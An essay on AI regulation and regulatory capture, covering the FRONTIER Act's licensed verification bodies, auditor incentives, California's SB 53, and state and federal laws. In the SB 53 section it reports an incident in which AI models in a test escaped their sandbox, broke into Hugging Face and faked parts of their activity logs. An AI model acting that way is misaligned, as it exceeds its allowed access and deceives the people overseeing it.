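The FRONTIER Act would put part of this design into federal law. Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced it as H.R. 9925 on July 23, 2026, with five original cosponsors, including Democrat Lori Trahan (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes it as a stand-alone bill drawn from the broader Great American AI Act. As of early December, it had not become law.

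The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House of Representatives bill, sets different duties for two tiers of developer and relies on two kinds of outside examiner. Auditors check whether a company has followed its own safety plan. Independent verification organisations (IVOs), which are licensed private bodies, assess whether the plan and the company's other risk controls are good enough.

| | Large frontier developer | Very large frontier developer |
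|---|---|---|
| Revenue over three years | More than $50 million | More than $5 billion |
| Spending on AI development over three years | At least $1 billion | At least $10 billion |
| Outside checks | Yearly compliance audit | Yearly compliance audit, plus IVO reports at least every six months |
| Rule on pay | Auditor's pay may not depend on the result | Same rule for the auditor, but none for the IVO |

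The Department of Commerce would write the conflict-of-interest rules for IVOs, and could use them to fill the gap in the last row. It would license only applicants that it found to be independent of the AI industry and to have an adequate plan for their assessments. It would have to revoke an IVO's licence if the plan proved misleading, or if the IVO seriously departed from it, lost its independence, let its methods become obsolete or neglected its legal duties.

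An IVO would also lose its licence if models it had verified turned out not to be acceptably safe, unless it showed that it had reported the problem and recommended an adequate remedy, and that the developer was at fault for not acting. This rewards candid warnings, but IVOs may also list every conceivable weakness to protect themselves.

Other parts of the bill weaken the incentive to be careful. If a model that a licensed IVO had assessed were involved in a catastrophe, victims could sue the IVO only for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct, which they would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. Some protection may be necessary before anyone will take the job, but the credit-rating agencies had similar protection. The IVOs would at least have a government supervisor. The Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programmes for Congress, would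 also report every year on how many IVOs exist, whether they can meet demand and how independent they are of the AI industry, though it could only recommend changes.

*Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (Weil, 2026) describes how states have also tried the idea. California's SB 813 would have protected developers from some lawsuits if they met the standards of a private organisation accredited by the state attorney general. Fathom, a nonprofit where Ball was a fellow, backed the bill, which failed in the 2026 session. Connecticut enacted a pilot scheme in the spring of 2026 that lets its consumer-protection department approve up to five IVOs. Their certificates will help companies defend themselves in court without giving them full immunity. Virginia has told a state commission to study the model.

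### Who chooses and pays the examiner

Weil, a law professor, objects that developers would typically choose and pay the independent verification organisations (IVOs) that judge them. Competition, which is supposed to improve private regulation, would then favour the most lenient IVO. Credit ratings suffered similar damage because bond issuers paid the rating agencies and could shop around for a favourable rating. Supporters answer that government can revoke the licences of lax IVOs. Weil replies that a government with the expertise to second-guess IVOs and the independence to resist powerful companies would have much less need for IVOs.

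In a hypothetical example, an IVO has four clients that will each pay it $2 million a year for five years, so its licence is worth $40 million. It finds a serious weakness at one of them. A strict report adds a 50% chance of losing that client, an expected loss of $5 million. A lenient report carries a 5% chance that the government finds out and revokes the licence, an expected loss of $2 million. Leniency therefore saves the IVO an expected $3 million. The table shows three ways to reverse this incentive.

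| Arrangement | Expected loss from a strict report | Expected loss from a lenient report |
|---|---|---|
| Developer chooses the IVO, 5% chance of detection | $5 million | $2 million |
| Government assigns the IVO at random | None | $2 million |
| Developer chooses, 20% chance of detection | $5 million | $8 million |
| Examiner also insures the developer, 5% chance of detection | $5 million | $7 million |

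Under random assignment, the developer cannot dismiss the IVO for a strict report, so even a small risk of losing the licence makes honesty more profitable than leniency. If the developer chooses the IVO, the chance of detection must exceed 12.5% for honesty to be more profitable. The last row assumes that leniency leaves a fault in place that raises the chance of a $500 million claim by one percentage point. An insurer would have to pay that claim, so leniency costs it another $5 million on average.

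Weil prefers this last arrangement and would require AI developers to carry liability insurance. The insurer would either assess the developer or hire specialists to do so, and would lose money if it underestimated the risk. Underwriters Laboratories, the American product-testing body that supporters of private regulation often cite, began in 1894 with backing from fire insurers who needed to know whether electrical equipment was safe. Government would set the minimum coverage and check that insurers could pay, without having to judge which models are safe. That would leave less to capture, although both companies and advocates would have a strong interest in how high the minimum was.

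Insurance works less well for extreme risks because an insurer can lose only what it has. Suppose an insurer has $2 billion and a careless assessment adds a 1 in 10,000 chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe. The expected cost to society is $100 million, but the insurer's expected loss is only $200,000, which may be less than the price of a careful assessment. Weil accepts that premiums will not reflect the most extreme risks. For these, Weil would keep public oversight, make insurers disclose their risk assessments and hold insurers liable for false ones. Weil also suggests making all frontier developers share the cost of a catastrophe that any one of them causes, as US nuclear operators do. Many precautions that prevent ordinary claims, such as better security against model theft, should also reduce the extreme risks, but nobody knows by how much.

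### An experiment with auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on whether it matters who pays the auditor comes from industrial pollution. In Gujarat, India, certain factories had to hire private auditors to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment, run with the regulator, on 473 of these factories. A control group of 240 kept choosing and paying their own auditors. For the other 233, the regulator assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Independent engineers repeated a random sample of the auditors' measurements, and in the second year the auditors' pay depended partly on accuracy.

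False reporting was common under the old system. Auditors in the control group reported that 7% of particulate matter readings broke the legal limit, but repeat measurements put the true figure at 59%. Auditors under the new rules were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied. The factories they audited also cut their emissions by about 0.21 standard deviations on average.

The FRONTIER Act lacks most of these reforms. Very large developers would choose their own IVOs, and the bill provides no central pool, fixed fee or reward for accuracy. Its closest equivalent to the repeat measurements is a provision letting the Department of Commerce order an extra assessment to reproduce or validate an IVO's findings. The department could do this at any time but would never have to. The ban on result-based pay for compliance auditors helps less than a central pool would, since a developer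 could still replace a strict auditor the following year.

The Gujarat result may not carry over to AI. An engineer can measure smoke from a chimney again and compare the reading with a legal limit, whereas two competent IVOs might honestly disagree about whether a model is acceptably safe. It would be difficult to pay IVOs for accuracy without a correct answer to check their findings against. Gujarat also had hundreds of factories and a pool of auditors with standard skills, while frontier AI has a few developers, and a new examiner may need months of confidential access to understand one of them. The experiment introduced its main reforms together, so it can't show how well random assignment would work alone. Still, the experiment makes it hard to argue that reputation is enough to keep auditors honest when their clients choose and pay them.

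### Advocates as examiners

Many of the people with the skills to run an IVO come from organisations that worry about catastrophic risk, such as METR, a prominent nonprofit that tests advanced models for dangerous abilities. Hadfield and Clark note that METR grew out of a research centre founded by Paul Christiano, and that both he and METR's founder, Beth Barnes, had worked at OpenAI. In September 2026 critics objected to METR's ties both to the companies and to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good and whose donors fund much AI safety research. METR's stated policy has been to take no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, although it has used free computing credits and model access from them. That policy addresses much of the worry about company money but not the complaint about shared beliefs.

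The FRONTIER Act would do little to address that complaint. It requires independence "from the artificial intelligence industry" but does not mention advocacy groups. IVOs would have to report their funding sources, including foundation grants, to the department, but the bill would not treat those grants as a conflict of interest. IVOs may come to rely on such grants. Ball expects philanthropists to be willing to fund private regulators generously, and Hadfield and Clark think that some nonprofit testers would need new donations to grow.

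The bill's safety standard leaves so much to judgment that an examiner's beliefs could affect the result. A model is acceptable if its expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks. An IVO that puts the chance of disaster at 1 in 100 could reject a model that another IVO would approve because it puts the chance at 1 in 100,000, and neither could prove the other wrong. A private body would also be weighing benefits against dangers on the public's behalf, which brings back the democratic deficit.

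Letting developers choose their IVOs gives some protection against an IVO that wants to stop a developer's work, because no company would willingly hire one. Random assignment, which is aimed at capture by industry, would remove both this protection and the pressure on IVOs to be lenient. It would therefore become more important to decide which advocacy ties, if any, should disqualify an IVO. The bill limits the harm a biased IVO could do. An IVO could recommend changes and refer an imminent danger to the Secretary of Commerce, but only the Secretary could issue an emergency order.

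### The White House deadline for auditors

The largest companies may have outside auditors before Congress votes on any of these proposals. On September 29, 2026, they signed a voluntary accord with President Trump. On December 3, the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31 (Reuters, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, December 2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by January 31, 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors.

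The companies will therefore hire auditors before they know the standards for the controls those auditors may have to check. They will also do the hiring themselves, an arrangement that Weil criticises and that failed in Gujarat. The accord is voluntary, so it creates no licence that a lenient auditor could lose. The deadline alone does not settle whether an auditor may have ties to the industry or to advocacy groups, how much of a report the public will see, or what happens to a company that ignores a report.

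## Requiring disclosure without creating a licensing body

The regulators and auditors in these proposals would all have some power to approve or refuse, which is the power that anyone trying to capture them would want. A transparency-only law requires developers to publish safety plans and report incidents, but gives no official the power to approve or license a model. California enacted the first such law in the United States in September 2025, a year after Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a tougher bill, SB 1047.

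### What SB 53 requires

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) covers anyone who trains, or starts to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Most of its duties fall on large frontier developers, those that together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. The law concerns catastrophic risk, the chance that a model contributes to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or destroys over $1 billion of property. To count, an incident must involve the model helping to make a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

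| What a large developer must disclose | When | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Safety plan | Yearly review; material changes within 30 days | The public, with redactions |
| Report on each new model, summarising its risk assessments | By the time of release | The public, with redactions |
| Summary of risks from using its own models internally | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses | California's Office of Emergency Services, in confidence |
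| Critical safety incident | Within 15 days | Office of Emergency Services, in confidence |
| Critical safety incident with an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Within 24 hours | A suitable authority, such as the police |

The plan must explain, among other things, how the company decides that a model is dangerous, whether it uses outside assessors and how it guards against theft. The company must follow the plan and may not make materially false or misleading statements about doing so.

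SB 53 also forbids developers from silencing or punishing certain whistleblowers. It protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical incidents, if they raise concerns with the state Attorney General, a federal authority or their superiors. Late amendments narrowed this group, according to *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025). Other employees must rely on California's general whistleblower law.

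Only the Attorney General can sue for penalties, which apply only to large developers and cannot exceed $1 million per violation. Even the smallest of these companies takes in more than that in a day. SB 53 gives no official the power to:

- license a developer or approve a model before release;
- delay, restrict or withdraw a model;
- set the level of risk that a model may pose;
- order a company to adopt a stricter safety plan;
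- make a company hire an outside auditor.

### The argument that little is left to capture

The case for this approach as a safeguard is that a disclosure law leaves little to capture. This holds if people capture a regulator to gain discretionary power that they can use against rivals or a technology, and if the law gives officials little of that power.

SB 53's defenders mostly give reasons other than preventing capture. In *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), written for the American Enterprise Institute, John Bailey calls mandatory transparency the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study led by Scott Singer, warns that early rules may entrench bad policy, while late ones may leave people exposed to serious harm. Disclosure produces evidence in the meantime. A Brookings article likewise presents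 disclosure as the source of information that later policy will need. These reasons bear on capture indirectly, because officials who do not yet know what a safe model looks like would have to rely on someone else's judgment when granting a licence.

The first premise fits Stigler's incumbents, who want barriers against new rivals, and advocates who want to slow AI down, but not a company that wants to be left alone. Such a company has no use for a powerful regulator, and a law that creates none already gives it much of what it wants. Weak regulation was among the outcomes that Wei and colleagues' experts mainly feared, so the argument leaves out a large part of the problem.

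### Plans that companies write for themselves

Officials have little say over what a safety plan contains, so the discretion lies with the companies. Suppose one developer promises in its plan to have outside testing done before every release, while another promises only to consider it. If both skip the test, only the first has broken the law. Vague promises are therefore safer for companies, and a company that regrets a firm promise can change it by publishing the new version with a justification.

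A dispute of this kind arose about a month after the law took effect in January 2026. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that a watchdog group called the Midas Project accused OpenAI of releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that its own plan required. OpenAI had rated the model a high cybersecurity risk, and the plan called for extra protection against deception and sabotage at that level. OpenAI replied that the protection was necessary only if a model could also work independently for long periods, and that it believed this model could not. It conceded that the plan's wording was ambiguous and that it had no definitive test for such independence. OpenAI had written the rule, and it was also interpreting the rule and supplying the evidence. The Attorney General could have challenged OpenAI's reading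 in court, but the office would not confirm or deny that it was investigating.

Companies also make the first decision about what to redact. They may remove whatever is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns permit, and keep the full text for five years. An investigator could check a suspicious redaction later, but SB 53 assigns nobody to check redactions routinely. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) mainly objects that the law lacks any systematic way to verify compliance. ARI, which campaigns for AI regulation, says enforcement will depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions.

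### Discretion in the law's first year

Officials still have some discretion, as their response to the most serious incident of 2026 showed. In July, OpenAI disclosed that models in a cybersecurity test had escaped their isolated environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. An official from the Office of Emergency Services told a legislative hearing in August that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.

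The law counts an incident as critical if it involves certain kinds of death or injury, or catastrophic harm. An incident is also critical if a model deceives its developer to get around controls and this materially raises catastrophic risk, unless it happens in a test designed to provoke such behaviour. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* says the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running.

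An official could instead argue that this was reportable deception, because OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking, not deception of OpenAI, and METR later found that the agents had faked parts of their activity logs. The state's reading may still be correct, and it is not evidence that OpenAI influenced anyone. But someone had to choose between two plausible readings, and a company would benefit if the person making that choice favored it.

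The Attorney General's choice of whether to sue matters more. A company that wants leniency needs the Attorney General only to do nothing, and outsiders cannot easily tell favouritism from a lack of evidence because investigations are confidential. SB 53 is less useful for attacking a company, since the Attorney General would have to prove a violation and could win only a modest penalty. Older laws are more powerful, and a captured attorney general could use them whether or not SB 53 existed. The title page of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed against OpenAI in November 2026, cites the state's unfair-competition law and a public-nuisance statute but not SB 53.

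There is still little official evidence of how well SB 53 works. The largest developers already published safety plans voluntarily, as the Legislature noted in the act, so the main change was to make those plans binding. The state's first anonymised summaries of incident and whistleblower reports are not due until January 2027. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying. No penalty under SB 53 appears to have been made public by early December.

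Ziosi and colleagues want California to strengthen the organisations that evaluate models and to ensure that government learns enough about serious incidents. They describe SB 53's approach as trusting companies while empowering government to verify their claims. The law relies much more on trust than on verification, since it lets officials review the reports they receive but gives them no power to inspect a company or order an audit. Ziosi and colleagues also list choices California still has to make, including which companies to cover, how detailed safety plans should be and which incident reports to prioritise. Companies and advocates both have reason to push for the choices they prefer.

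The later careers of the study's contributors show how few experts there are to make these choices. One now works at the Office of Emergency Services and another at Anthropic. Two have moved to Coefficient Giving, which funds AI safety work. Dean Ball, who advised on the study, has joined OpenAI. None of this shows bias, but SB 53 has no cooling-off rule for the officials who administer it.

### Who interprets what companies publish

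Advocates can gain influence under a disclosure law without holding any office. Safety plans are long and technical, so journalists and legislators turn to specialists to explain them, and many of the specialists who watch AI companies most closely work for safety groups. Encode, for example, helped shape SB 53 and now helps the public judge whether companies obey it. A California Legislature analysis lists Encode as one of three organisations that were the source of the bill. Its general counsel, Nathan Calvin, later publicly disputed OpenAI's reading of its own safety plan and commented in the press on the Hugging Face attack.

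Companies' statements can also be used against them in lawsuits. Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), filed for four advocacy groups including Public Citizen, seeks an injunction against five AI companies in a California court. It opens with the companies' own warnings, such as Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that AI's future goes very badly. These warnings came from interviews, papers and a securities filing, not from SB 53 disclosures, but the case still gives companies' lawyers a reason to advise disclosing as little as the law allows.

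Supporters of disclosure can reply that publication lets people of every view check the companies, the advocates and the state. Anyone who thought the Midas Project had misread OpenAI's plan could read the plan and say so. A rival company or a free-market think tank has the same access as a safety group, and nobody has to decide who gets a seat on a board. This seems right for safety plans and model reports, and it is an advantage over proposals that rely on boards or licensed examiners.

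Disclosure is a much weaker safeguard when companies report to the state in confidence. SB 53 exempts incident reports, internal risk assessments and whistleblower reports from California's public-records law. If the Office of Emergency Services ignored a report from a favoured company, outsiders would probably never know. Officials may pass incident and whistleblower reports to the Legislature or the federal government, but they don't have to.

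### Influence over the drafting

When a law gives its administrators little power, legislators become the more attractive target for capture. SB 1047 would have required yearly outside audits and a way to shut models down, but SB 53 requires neither. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, reports that in July 2025 legislators added to SB 53 a duty to retain an outside evaluator, then removed it before the final text. *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that the law emerged weaker after lobbying by the technology industry.

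This is better evidence of corrosive capture than most, because *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), written by experts Newsom convened after the veto, had proposed outside evaluations. It still falls short of Carpenter and Moss's standard, because legislators may have thought the duty premature or accepted its removal to get Newsom's signature.

In August 2026, after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had lobbied against. It wanted the law to require monitoring of models during training and testing, and better cybersecurity throughout development. In *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), Darren Kimura, who runs an AI control company, said that the costs could protect established companies from new competitors, and that the measures might also be necessary.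 A year earlier, OpenAI had warned that compliance could burden young companies.

For now, the $500 million threshold would exempt most start-ups if the new duties applied only to large developers. From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions, after considering the views of industry, academics and others. It can only advise, so anyone who wanted to change the threshold would still have to persuade the Legislature.

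### New York's office and Illinois's audits

New York and Illinois have passed laws similar to SB 53, but each adds a target for capture that SB 53 lacks. New York's RAISE Act creates an office within the state's Department of Financial Services to assess large developers and report on them every year. The office cannot license models, but its reports could damage a company or, if generous, protect it, so both industry and advocates will care who runs the office.

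RAISE and SB 53 leave outside evaluation optional, while Illinois's SB 315 makes it compulsory, according to CSIS. In Illinois, the auditor therefore becomes a new target for capture, as does whoever defines what makes an auditor competent and independent. Compulsory evaluation adds a check on the plans companies write for themselves, but also the risk that they will shop for lenient auditors. The effects may reach well beyond Illinois, since the GW Regulatory Studies Center expects many frontier developers to follow the strictest standard the three states have in common.

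### Federal preemption

Companies that don't get the laws they want from states can seek them from the federal government. Federal law can override, or preempt, state law, and SB 53 provides that it does not apply where this happens. In 2025 Congress considered a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws but dropped it. That December, President Trump issued an executive order that created a task force to challenge such laws in court and outlined possible limits on federal funding for states with "onerous" ones. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a light-touch national law that would preempt state AI laws.

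There are reasonable arguments for federal preemption of state AI laws. Frazier and Thierer, in *Blue States Plot to Defeat Trump's AI Policy Vision*, object to a few large states imposing their concerns on the rest of the country, and a single set of rules would be cheaper to follow. Whether preemption serves the public or the industry depends largely on what replaces the state laws. A federal law with outside examiners, as the FRONTIER Act proposes, could provide stronger oversight than SB 53. A moratorium on state laws with no federal replacement would remove even the duty to publish a plan, and companies would need to persuade Congress only once to get it.

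A less obvious loophole in SB 53 is that it does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal agency. An administration could therefore try to release a favoured company from some of its duties by writing conflicting terms into a contract, without a vote in Congress.
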